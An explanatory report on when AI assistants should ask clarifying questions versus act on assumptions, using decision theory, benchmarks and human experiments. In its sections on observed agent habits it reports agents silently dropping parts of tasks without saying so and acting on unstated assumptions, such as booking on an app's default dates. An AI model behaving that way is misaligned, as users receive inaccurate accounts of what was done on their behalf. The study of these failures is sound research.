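# When an AI assistant should ask clarifying questions

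## What the assistant has to decide

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user because the answer could change what the assistant does next. Assistants need these questions because people leave details out of their requests. Most omissions are harmless because the missing detail is obvious or makes no difference. But some requests are underspecified, meaning that they fit several things the user might want, each of which calls for a different action. The assistant then has to decide whether to interrupt the user with a question or carry on.

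*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London" and notes that it doesn't specify a budget, departure times or a limit on stopovers. The request also leaves out the dates, the departure airport, whether the ticket is one way or return, and which of London's several airports the traveller wants, or even whether they mean London, Ontario. Some of these gaps matter much more than others. A traveller who lands at Gatwick instead of Heathrow loses perhaps an hour, while one with a ticket for the wrong week may lose the whole fare. The user's intent is what they want done, including everything the request leaves unsaid, and the assistant never sees it directly.

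The assistants in this report run on language models. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply by making that prediction over and over. A model trained only to predict will continue text but not necessarily help the user, so developers train it further on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. An agent is a language model that also takes actions with tools. Software passes the model's commands to a browser, a file system or a booking page and returns the results. If a chatbot misreads the London request, it writes a useless paragraph, but an agent that makes the same mistake buys a ticket.

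### Gaps only the user can fill

Dong and colleagues write that no model, however capable, can resolve the ambiguity in the London request without outside input. This is right about the dates but less clear about the stopovers, because outside input can come from sources other than the user. For example, past bookings may show that this traveller always flies direct.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction. An agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events from the life of one invented user, and is given 130 underspecified tasks. For each omitted detail, the designers decided in advance whether the answer is in the log or only the user knows it. For example, if the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from earlier reservations, so asking about it wastes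 the user's time. The agent does have to ask how many people are coming and at what time, because past reservations don't contain tomorrow's details.

The same goes for files and search results. An agent that repairs a program can open the project to see which version of a library it uses, so it shouldn't ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its question-writing model, "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools." This is a good rule, but a lookup can mislead. Some of the tasks that Ning and colleagues wrote involve a user who booked window seats for years and has lately switched to the aisle. The most common choice in the log is then the wrong one, and an agent that relies on it is still guessing, even though it has evidence for its guess.

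Unlike some missing facts, permission can't be found by searching. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose software that checks each action an agent is about to take and distinguishes missing facts from missing authority. Suppose the user has set a limit of $100 and the agent does not know the fare. The software fetches the fare from the airline. If the fare is $120, the software tells the user that it is $20 over the limit, and the user has to raise the limit before the booking can go ahead.

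### The options

For each gap in the London request the assistant can do one of several things.

- Ask, and wait for the answer before doing anything that depends on it. "Which dates, and is there a price you don't want to go above?"
- Look the answer up, in the user's calendar or past bookings, say.
- Assume silently. The assistant takes the cheapest fare on whatever date the booking page happened to show and reports that the flight is booked.
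- Assume and say so. "I've taken it that you're leaving from Manchester on Friday evening." The user can now object, which helps only if the objection arrives while the ticket is still refundable.
- Do the safe part first and ask about the rest. The assistant searches, draws up a shortlist and asks which flight to buy.

Researchers have not given these options equal attention. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier work on clarification generally assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. If it does, the user has no chance to correct the assistant, so stating an assumption is no more useful than making it silently.

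In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and sorted how the models handled missing information. Some asked and waited for a reply, some answered and asked at the same time, and others went ahead on assumptions, whether stated or unstated. Occasionally a model dropped the part of the task that depended on the missing detail and didn't say so. These habits varied partly by model family. Most of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's models more often left them unstated. Song and colleagues give the example of a user who relies on public transport and books a room based on a travel plan, then finds that the plan assumed a car.

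An assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by covering every likely interpretation of a request. When asked how to limit a child's tablet time automatically, Claude asked which device it was, whereas GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking anything. Covering several interpretations in text has little downside beyond some extra reading for the user. The approach doesn't work for purchases, because a user who asks for a ticket to London doesn't want a separate ticket for each interpretation.

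Agents make silent assumptions in two different ways. When Ning and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand, they found cases where the agent had noticed that a detail was missing and filled it in anyway. In its written reasoning, one Qwen model often considered asking and then justified a guess instead. In other runs, the missing detail never came up. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, left the app's default dates in place. A better rule for choosing between asking and guessing would not help this agent, because it never considered the choice.

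### Questions of other kinds

An agent may need to ask the user something for reasons other than clarification. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several shirts among the recent orders and has to ask a clarifying question about which one the user means. It may then find that the larger size is out of stock, in which case it has to report that the task is impossible as it stands and get a new instruction. Or it may find that the price has gone up and ask whether to go ahead.

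The question about the price is a request for approval. The definition at the start of this section does not quite distinguish such requests from clarifying questions, because a "no" would change what the agent does next, just as an answer about the shirt would. The difference is that an agent requesting approval has fully worked out the action and lacks only the go-ahead, whereas an agent asking a clarifying question lacks part of the intent and so could not describe the right action.

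An agent can need information from the user without needing permission. In a run that *Fara-1.5* (2026) reproduces, a user told an agent to fill in and submit a feedback form but gave no text for a required comment box. The agent asked what to write, entered the reply word for word, and submitted the form without asking for permission, which the user had already given.

Small talk is easier to rule out, since no answer to "Looking forward to the trip?" would change the booking. Many of the questions agents ask are not much more useful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) recorded 609 questions from agents operating computers for a range of simulated users. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% did not concern a requirement at all. Some of the 53% were probably legitimate requests for approval, because when users had asked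 to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. Still, the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it clarifies.

### Two errors

An assistant can err by asking an unnecessary question or by guessing wrong. An unnecessary question takes the user's time and attention, and work may stop until the user answers. The harm from a wrong guess includes both the effects of the wrong action and the work needed to repair them.

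An assistant that asks fewer unnecessary questions tends to make more wrong guesses, and vice versa, because it cannot see what the user intends. It can only estimate how likely its best guess is to be right, based on the wording, the history and what people usually mean. If it asks more readily, it will ask more often both when its guess would have been wrong and when it would have been right, because the two cases look much alike. To reduce both errors at once, the assistant has to get better at telling these cases apart.

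Ning and colleagues measured this trade-off using recall and precision. Recall is the share of details known only to the user that the agent's questions uncovered, and precision is the share of its questions that uncovered such a detail for the first time. The researchers first let agents decide when to ask, then also required them to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task.

| Agent | Setting | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully correct |
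|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | asks at will | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | added phase | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | asks at will | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | added phase | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Both agents got more tasks right with the added phase, but the last column doesn't account for the burden on the user. Claude Sonnet 5 went from interrupting the user about once every four tasks to more than once per task. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the user's history, it asked fewer pointless questions, but its recall also fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

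All of these questions were answered by a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and answers from a hidden intent, rather than by a person. Researchers rely on simulators because training and testing take thousands of conversations, more than they could ask of people. The usual design limits what the simulator says. In the version that Ning and colleagues used, it answers what the agent asks and volunteers nothing. The one in *AppWorld-UL* responds to questions outside its stock of answers with something like "Please decide it yourself". A simulator does not get bored or annoyed unless somebody builds that in. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did so in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* by giving their simulator limited patience. Simulated tests are therefore better at catching wrong guesses than at showing how needless questions affect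 people.

Which of the two errors is worse depends on the user and the request. According to Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, it matters how much the user values speed over care and whether one reading of the request is clearly the most likely. Current models appear to tend to guess, at least when nobody prompts them to ask. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that on vague queries where human annotators would ask at least 96% of the time, one model that wasn't prompted to ask did so about 2% of the time.

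### Where the problem comes from

The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers on human–computer interaction argued over whether software should act on the user's behalf or give the user better controls. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, letting either the user or the program take the lead. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high.

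Asking is best only in the middle band, where the program is unsure whether the user wants an appointment. If the user does not want one, a question is usually less annoying than a calendar opening unprompted. If the user does want one, a question is a little worse than simply getting it. The limits of the band depend on circumstances. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the program needs more confidence before it opens one. Horvitz also had LookOut offer more limited help when it could not complete a task. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left the rest to the user, an early example of an assistant doing the safe part of a task first.

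LookOut had one preset uncertainty to ask about, so it never had to come up with a question. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) examines how to choose one. Its dataset contains 77,097 posts from StackExchange help forums, each with a question that a reader asked and the answer it received. In one example, a poster wants help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system. A helper could sensibly ask which version of Ubuntu the poster has. Knowing the make of the wifi card would not help, and asking whether the poster runs one exact build is hardly better, because the helper would learn little from a "no". The paper's system took ten candidate questions from similar posts and estimated the likely answers to each, and how much more complete each answer would make the post. It then ranked the questions by their average gain in completeness, weighted by the likelihood of each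 answer.

Pairs of experts seldom agreed on the single best question for a post (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement), but they agreed much more on which questions were acceptable (0.58). So there is often no single right question. Every post in the collection had already drawn a question, so the system learned which question to ask but not whether to ask one. An assistant given the London request has to decide both.

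### Three views

One view is that the assistant should ask whenever it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the burden of the question on the user. A rival view is that it should normally act on its best guess, state its assumptions, and leave the user to correct it. A third view is that it should go ahead with actions that are easy to undo, but ask before taking any that are irreversible or have serious downsides.

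## The case for asking when the answer is worth more than it costs

The idea of weighing the value of an answer against the cost of getting it comes from statistical decision theory. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the theory for people who can pay for a sample before making a decision. A manager ordering stock, for example, can order now or first spend money to learn about demand. An assistant with an underspecified request faces much the same choice, except that asking mostly takes the user's time.

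### A ticket to Newport

Britain has a Newport in south Wales and another in Essex, both with train stations. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket to Newport for a client meeting. From what it knows, the agent estimates a 0.8 probability that the user means the one in Wales and 0.2 that they mean the one in Essex. The user would lose 100 minutes if the agent bought the wrong ticket, and answering a question would take them 2 minutes.

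If the agent buys the Wales ticket without asking, it is right four times in five and wastes 100 minutes one time in five, an average loss of 20 minutes. If it asks, and the user is sure to know the answer, the ticket is always right and the only loss is the 2 minutes spent asking, so it should ask.

The general version needs some notation. Write θ for an intent (here, Wales or Essex) and b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives it. Together these probabilities make up the agent's belief, b. The utility U(a, θ) is how good action a turns out to be if the intent is θ. In this example it is 0 for the right ticket and −100 for the wrong one. The agent doesn't know θ, so it averages over the possibilities to get the expected utility of each action:

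EU(a) = sum over θ of b(θ) × U(a, θ)

The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

V(b) = the largest EU(a) over all available actions a

For the Newport ticket this is −20. Now suppose the agent asks a question q. Each possible answer y would change its belief from b to an updated belief, b given y. The update follows Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the intents that made that answer more likely. The agent would then take whichever action is best under the new belief. It can't know in advance which answer it will get, so the value after the answer is another average:

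V(after q) = sum over y of P(y) × V(b given y)

The value of information is the difference between the two:

VoI(q) = V(after q) − V(b)

The agent should ask a question q only if VoI(q) is greater than c, the cost of asking. In the example, a reliable answer raises the value from −20 to 0, so it is worth 20 minutes, which is ten times c. When the agent has several possible questions, it should pick the one with the largest VoI(q) − c. Dong and colleagues build agents that estimate these quantities as they run, as do Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.

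The best action sometimes differs from the one that fits the user's most likely intent. If a mistaken Wales ticket took 500 minutes to fix and a mistaken Essex ticket took 100, buying Wales would lose 0.2 × 500 = 100 minutes on average and buying Essex would lose 0.8 × 100 = 80. An agent that couldn't ask should then buy the Essex ticket, even though the user is four times as likely to want Wales.

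### When the question stops being worth it

Suppose the losses are equal again, but the ticket is exchangeable and the user would notice a mistake as soon as the confirmation arrived. A wrong guess now wastes only 5 minutes. Acting loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute on average and asking still loses 2, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking, even though it is just as unsure as before.

The break-even point is easy to find. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong and L the loss if it is. Acting loses pL on average, and asking loses c if the answer is reliable. Asking is better when pL > c, which is to say when

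p > c/L

If asking a question takes 2 minutes and a mistake would waste 100 minutes, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If the mistake would waste only 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 40%.

With a threshold of 2%, about 49 in 50 of the questions just above it will only confirm what the agent was already going to do, and a user who keeps seeing the same confirmation may reasonably conclude that the agent asks too much. Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish the value of an answer once it is known from its value beforehand. If the user says "Wales", the answer was worth nothing, because the agent would have bought that ticket anyway. If the user says "Essex", it was worth 100 minutes. The agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so it has to use the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question that turns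 out to be unnecessary may therefore still have been worth asking.

Answers can also be wrong. The user may be booking for a colleague or may misread the question, or the agent may misread the reply. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time, whichever Newport is correct. An agent that follows it will buy the wrong ticket 10% of the time, so asking loses an average of 10 minutes to mistakes plus 2 for the question. The total of 12 minutes is still less than the 20 lost on average by not asking. More generally, if answers are right with probability r, asking and following the answer loses (1 − r)L + c, so the agent should ask only when p > c/L + (1 − r). In this case, the threshold is 12%.

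Suppose the agent finds an old email that raises the probability of Wales to 0.95. It asks anyway, and the user replies, "Essex, I think." In 1,000 such cases, Essex would be correct in 50, and the user would say so in 45 of them. Wales would be correct in the other 950, and the user would wrongly say Essex in 95. So 95 of the 140 "Essex" replies, or 68%, would be wrong, and the agent should still buy the ticket to Wales. It would make the same purchase if the user replied "Wales." The answer is worth nothing because it can't change what the agent should do. The agent would lose 7 minutes on average by asking, compared with 5 by acting immediately, and 12 if it asked and then followed the user's answer.

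### A ceiling on what any question is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer give the name opportunity loss to the gap between what a decision-maker gets and what they would have got had they known the truth. Averaged over the agent's belief, the opportunity loss of the best available action is its expected regret:

Expected regret = sum over θ of b(θ) × (utility of the best action for θ − utility of the chosen action)

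For the original Newport ticket, expected regret is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 minutes. Expected regret always equals the value of a fully reliable answer, so it is also called the expected value of perfect information. A real answer can be worth less than this but never more.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984) explains the ceiling with an imaginary clairvoyant. The most a company should spend on investigating a fact is what it would pay the clairvoyant to reveal it. An assistant can use the ceiling to rule out asking before it thinks up questions or estimates the answers. With the exchangeable ticket, expected regret is 1 minute, so a 2-minute question would take more time than it saves on average, however well the assistant words it.

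Information never has negative value before its cost is subtracted, because the decision-maker can always ignore it and do what they were going to do. Tuisov (2026) gives the standard proof in *Search as Computation Allocation*. The proof takes the decision-maker's own probabilities as correct and, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note in their version, requires that the question leave the available actions and their results unchanged. This second condition matters for assistants. If the cheap fares sell out while the agent waits for a reply, asking has done harm, and the agent has to count that harm as part of the cost of asking.

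### Information gain

An assistant could also choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Many systems do this, usually measuring uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when one intent is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected fall in entropy from an answer is called information gain. The system in *CLAIM* (2026), for example, drafts several clarifying questions and selects the one with the highest information gain. The terminology is confusing because *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find questions that bear on a larger one, calls information gain "value of information".

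Howard's paper opens with an objection to this kind of measure. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. But a decision also depends on consequences. The Newport example shows how much the amount of information can differ from its value to a decision.

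| Wales / Essex | Cost of a wrong guess | Answer | Information gain | Value of information | With a 2-minute question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 100 min | always right | 0.72 bits | 20 min | ask |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 5 min | always right | 0.72 bits | 1 min | act |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 100 min | 90% right | 0.36 bits | 10 min | ask |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 100 min | always right | 0.29 bits | 5 min | ask |
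| 0.95 / 0.05 | 100 min | 90% right | 0.12 bits | 0 min | act |

No single cut-off in bits gives the right decision in all five rows. The agent should skip a question that yields 0.72 bits when mistakes are minor and ask one that yields 0.29 bits when they are serious. A threshold rule, which has the agent ask whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed level, fails for the same reason, since the first two rows start with the same uncertainty. In the last row, the answer removes about 40% of the agent's uncertainty but never changes the ticket.

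Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know what the work will cost it, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Although the second range is only twice as wide as the first, learning the rival bid in advance would add 27/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning its own cost would add just 1/96. The rival bid is more useful because knowing it lets the company choose whether to win the contract, while knowing its own cost only helps it avoid unprofitable contracts.

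Tuisov shows that information gain equals value of information when the final decision is itself a probability forecast, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other decisions, such as buying a ticket, Tuisov proves that picking the option with the most information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value, so a high information gain is a poor reason to ask a question. But when there is a limit to how bad a mistake can be, an answer that carries very little information about what matters can't be worth much, so it's reasonable to drop a question with low information gain.

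Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of the same assistant, one that sought value and one that sought information gain. They gave both versions ambiguous factual questions from simulated users who could not correct the final answer. With a small Llama model, the value-seeking version reached its best accuracy score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. The other version asked as many as nine and stayed just below 0.54. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the main benefit of seeking value was that users had fewer questions to answer. Still, information gain has the advantage that nobody has to specify how bad a mistake would be.

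### Questions that lead to better questions

The formula for V(after q) assumes that the agent acts as soon as it has the answer, which sometimes badly undervalues a question. Suppose the user doesn't know which Newport the meeting is in but does know who arranged it. The agent could ask for the organiser's name. The name doesn't show whether the meeting is in Wales or Essex, so if the agent had to buy the ticket straight afterwards, the answer would be worth 0 and the question would take 2 minutes. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore buys the Wales ticket and loses 20 minutes on average. But once the agent has the name, it can spend another 2 minutes asking the organiser, who knows which Newport it is, and lose only 4 minutes in total.

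An agent that plans more than one question ahead has to value each question partly for the later questions it makes possible. At every point, it compares acting now with asking the best available question, assuming that it will keep choosing well after each possible answer. The calculation works backwards from the last possible question and grows quickly with the number of questions. If the agent considers five questions at each step and each has three possible answers, there are 15 cases to consider one question ahead and 3,375 three questions ahead. Practical systems mostly look only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own one-step estimate "tractable but myopic".

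Answers can also be worth more together than separately. In Howard's bidding problem, learning both the rival bid and its own cost adds 29/96 to the company's expected profit, slightly more than the 28/96 total of their separate values. Once the company knows the rival bid, knowing its own cost is worth 2/96, twice what it was worth before. The effect is small there, but in some cases all the value comes from having both answers, as with the keys to a door with two locks.

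### Do people decide this way?

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people ask clarifying questions when the theory predicts they should. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list all the drinks, only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or they could ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied how predictable the customer's taste was and whether the full list had four or eight drinks.

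With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the customer's taste was uncertain (an effect of 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.75 to 2.48). With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked (−0.21, from −0.99 to 0.58), and they listed all the drinks instead. Decision theory predicts this interaction, because not knowing what the customer wants matters little when an easy response covers every possibility.

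The second experiment was about instructions and had 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded. In one scene, a friend in a kitchen says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. In the high-stakes version of such scenes, a mistake might mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions.

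Their ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when some uncertainty appeared, but changed by only 0.03 points when uncertainty increased further. Ratings for going ahead without asking fell at both steps, by 26 points and then by another 8. Higher stakes raised the ratings for asking by 4.5 points, which seems small given the difference between a cabinet and a demolished door.

A flat response to extra uncertainty is consistent with the theory. Someone who has to guess between two cabinets is wrong half the time, and if that already justifies a question, a third cabinet can't justify it any further. But the result also fits a cruder habit of asking whenever there is any doubt. An interaction between uncertainty and the stakes of a mistake would distinguish the theory from this habit, but it was weak in this experiment. The first bit of uncertainty raised ratings for asking by 21 points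 when the stakes were high and by 19 when they were low, with heavily overlapping intervals. The good evidence for the interaction comes from the bar.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then modeled the first experiment using expected regret. A partial list scores 1 if it suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't, while the full list always suits the customer but loses points for its length. The expected regret of the best response is therefore the chance that the partial list is wrong or the penalty for the full list, whichever is smaller. The fitted chance of being wrong was 0.17 for predictable customers and 0.49 for unpredictable ones, and the fitted penalty was 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. Regret is therefore 0.11 for both kinds of customer when there are four drinks, but with eight it is 0.17 for predictable customers and 0.32 for unpredictable ones. In the model, people become gradually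 more likely to ask as regret rises, with even odds at about 0.18.

This model predicted the choices better than versions that left out either cost or uncertainty. It matched how often people asked, but not everything else they did. When the customer's taste was uncertain, participants tended to offer whichever category the story had mentioned last, which the model doesn't explain. The researchers did not fit the model to the second experiment. They also didn't vary the cost of asking, and participants had nothing to lose by questioning an imaginary customer. The results support the idea that people weigh something like expected regret, but can't show that people strike the right balance.

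### Where the numbers come from

The agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, and the rule is only as good as those estimates. An agent that is 99% sure of Wales when it should be 80% sure will act because it expects to lose 1 minute on average, but it will actually lose an average of 20. Dong and colleagues compared their models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right. They found a reasonable match in an animal-guessing game and a worse one in medical diagnosis, where good probabilities would matter more.

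Defenders of the rule can reply that it doesn't need precise probabilities. If a question takes 2 minutes and a mistake wastes 100, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 2%, so it doesn't need to know whether that chance is 5%, 20% or 50%. Precision matters only near the threshold, where a wrong decision wastes little time. If the chance is 3%, an agent that acts without asking loses 3 minutes on average instead of 2.

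That reply doesn't cover intents the agent never thought of. If the agent doesn't consider Essex a possible destination, it will calculate that any question about the destination has no value. The same thing happened with the agent that left an app's default travel dates in place.

Utilities are harder to estimate than probabilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing them. Raiffa and Schlaifer had a partial answer for business decisions. A shopkeeper may not be able to calculate the full profit from an order because purchasing, receiving and accounting costs are hard to trace. But if those costs are about the same for any order size, they cancel out, and the shopkeeper only has to estimate how much worse a wrong order is than the right one.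 Similarly, the agent only needs to know whether the wrong ticket would be worse than losing 10 minutes, not what the Newport meeting is worth. At a 20% chance of error, a 2-minute question is worth asking if the loss would be greater than that.

Designers who refuse to put a number on mistakes still weigh them against questions. An agent that asks when it has a 5% chance of being wrong, but not when it has a 1% chance, is treating a mistake as between 20 and 100 times as bad as a question. Its designer chose that ratio, knowingly or not. This is a good reason to state the ratio, though it is still hard to estimate.

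The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to count. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count mainly the user's effort, and let users set how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, however many came before it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. People who ask questions sometimes bear costs themselves, such as looking incompetent in front of a superior, but an assistant that works for the user should not count costs of that kind.

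Counting other people's losses can change whether an agent should ask. Suppose that exchanging the wrong Newport ticket takes the user 5 minutes but also puts the traveller on a later train, which makes three clients each wait 20 minutes. If the agent counts only the user's time, buying the ticket without asking loses 1 minute on average, so it should buy. But a mistake wastes 65 minutes once everyone's time is included, which raises the average loss to 13 minutes, so the agent should ask.

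## The case for acting on an assumption and letting the user correct it

Asking a question takes the user's time even when the agent would have guessed right, while acting on a guess takes it only when the guess is wrong. The agent buying the Newport ticket guesses right four times in five, so if it buys without asking, one user in five has to get the ticket changed. Asking would take all five users 2 minutes each, so buying without asking takes less time overall if the change takes under 10 minutes.

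This saving exists only if the user can still respond after the agent acts, so studies that end the conversation at that point can't show any advantage from acting first.

### What people learn from a draft

A user who looks at a draft can see how the agent interpreted their request, including choices the agent didn't know it was making. For example, an agent that leaves an app's default travel dates in place without noticing won't ask about them, but the user can see them on the booking.

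People also often can't describe what they want until they see it. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic writes about "unknown knowns" in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026). These are criteria that a person would never think to write down but would recognise on sight. Shihipar finds visual design hard to put into words, so he asks for a page with four very different versions of a dashboard and reacts to them. If the agent had asked in advance which layout he preferred, his answer would have been unreliable.

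Drafts don't help a user who can't judge them. When Shihipar used Claude to edit a video, the colours looked muted. Shihipar had no idea what good colour grading looked like, so asked Claude to explain the subject instead of producing a few variations to pick from.

A draft can settle several details at once. Suppose a request leaves five details open and the agent has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. At 2 minutes a question, asking about all five takes 10 minutes. A draft will contain at least one mistake 41% of the time. If the user spots every mistake and a single 8-minute revision fixes them all, corrections take about 3.3 minutes on average. Putting all five questions in one message would probably take the user less than 10 minutes, but it would be faster than acting first only if it took less than 3.3.

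The revision may take much longer than 8 minutes if the agent has already built a lot on the wrong assumption. Shihipar warns that a small change in what a program should do can require very different code, and that an agent may have trouble undoing its earlier changes. The remedy is to start with a quick draft, for example by having the agent mock up a new toolbar with fake data before it touches the real app. Shihipar relies heavily on drafts but still has Claude ask about whatever is ambiguous after the mock-ups, one question at a time, giving priority to questions whose answers would change the program's architecture, which is hard to change later.

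### When the user misses a mistake

All of these calculations assume that the user notices every mistake. To drop that assumption, let d be the probability that the user notices a mistake in time to fix it, and r the cost of the correction. As before, p is the probability that the guess is wrong and L is the loss if the mistake stands. Then

Average loss from acting = p × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

For the Newport ticket, p is 0.2 and L is 100 minutes. Suppose changing the ticket takes 8 minutes. If the user notices every mistake, acting loses 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 minutes on average. That is less than the 2 minutes a question takes, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking. If the user misses one mistake in ten, acting loses 0.2 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 100) = 3.44 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

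| Mistakes the user notices | Average loss from acting | With a 2-minute question |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.6 min | act |
| 99% | 1.78 min | act |
| 90% | 3.44 min | ask |
| 50% | 10.8 min | ask |
| none | 20 min | ask |

The break-even point comes from setting the loss from acting equal to c, the cost of the question:

d = (L − c/p) / (L − r)

Here the user must notice at least 90/92, or about 98%, of the agent's mistakes, which is a lot to expect of someone glancing at a confirmation email. The required share falls quickly as the agent's guesses improve. If the agent has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the user needs to notice just 65% of the mistakes. If it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong, it should ask even if the user would notice every mistake, because the corrections alone would take more than 2 minutes on average.

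The time a missed mistake wastes also matters. If it were 20 minutes instead of 100, the original agent could buy the ticket even if the user missed one mistake in ten, since it would lose 1.84 minutes on average.

Stating an assumption doesn't change the agent's guess, so p and L stay the same and only d changes. Suppose a user who reads "Your ticket is booked" notices half of all wrong tickets, while one who reads "I've booked Newport in Wales, not the one in Essex" notices 99%. With these invented percentages, stating the assumption cuts the average loss from 10.8 minutes to 1.78. That is enough to make acting better than asking, which it wasn't when the assumption was silent. The case for acting first therefore depends mostly on the agent stating its assumption, except where the result itself makes a mistake obvious.

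The agent has to state its assumption before the user acts on it. In the example from Song and colleagues, the user had already booked a room when they found out that their travel plan assumed a car. In the formula, a user who first sees "Wales" on the train counts as having missed the mistake, even though they have now noticed it. The agent also can't tell whether a user who doesn't reply has agreed or hasn't read the message.

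### How people handle ambiguous instructions

People who work together often act before asking for clarification. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied records of pairs of people building structures in a simplified version of Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The other, the builder, placed the blocks and had to rely on the architect's typed instructions. For 100 of these conversations, the researchers combined two existing sets of labels, one for questions and one for ambiguous references.

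The researchers examined 40 phrases that could refer to two or more things. Of these, 24 referred to something earlier in the conversation, usually with a word like "that", and 16 referred to something in the block world, such as "the red end" of a structure. No builder asked directly about any of the 16, and only one of the 24 had a related question nearby. Instead, builders placed some blocks and then checked, typically with "like that?". The conversations contained 218 questions that asked for confirmation and 182 that asked for clarification.

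Acting first sometimes made extra work. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead without asking what that meant, then had to make extensive revisions. A language model given the same conversation up to that point generated the question of whether to mirror the blocks, which would have been a good one for the builder to ask.

People rarely asked, but this is only limited evidence for acting on assumptions, because most of the ambiguous phrases were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers, so even someone who weighed the value of each question wouldn't ask. The setting also suits acting first unusually well, because the architect can see the blocks and the builder can quickly remove them. Builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour.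 The blocks came in six colours, so a blind guess would be wrong five times in six, and typing "what color blocks?" is quicker than rebuilding.

Madge and colleagues also tested several models on the 16 phrases about the block world. Llama 3.3 did best, asking relevant questions about five. The researchers' prompt required a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so this doesn't show that models are more inclined than people to ask. One person judged which questions were relevant, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

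### What developers tell agents to do

Companies that build agents have mostly favored acting, though they have made more exceptions over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggests that developers make the model persist with a task by instructing it not to ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". Under this instruction, the model should instead pick the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it after finishing. OpenAI repeated the instruction in a short guide to using GPT-5 for coding.

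"You can always adjust later" is close to true for code, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files, but it is false for a non-refundable ticket. The same prompting guide advises developers to spell out which actions are safe and unsafe. Documenting the assumption only at the end is also a weakness, because by then hours of work may rest on a mistake, which makes r larger.

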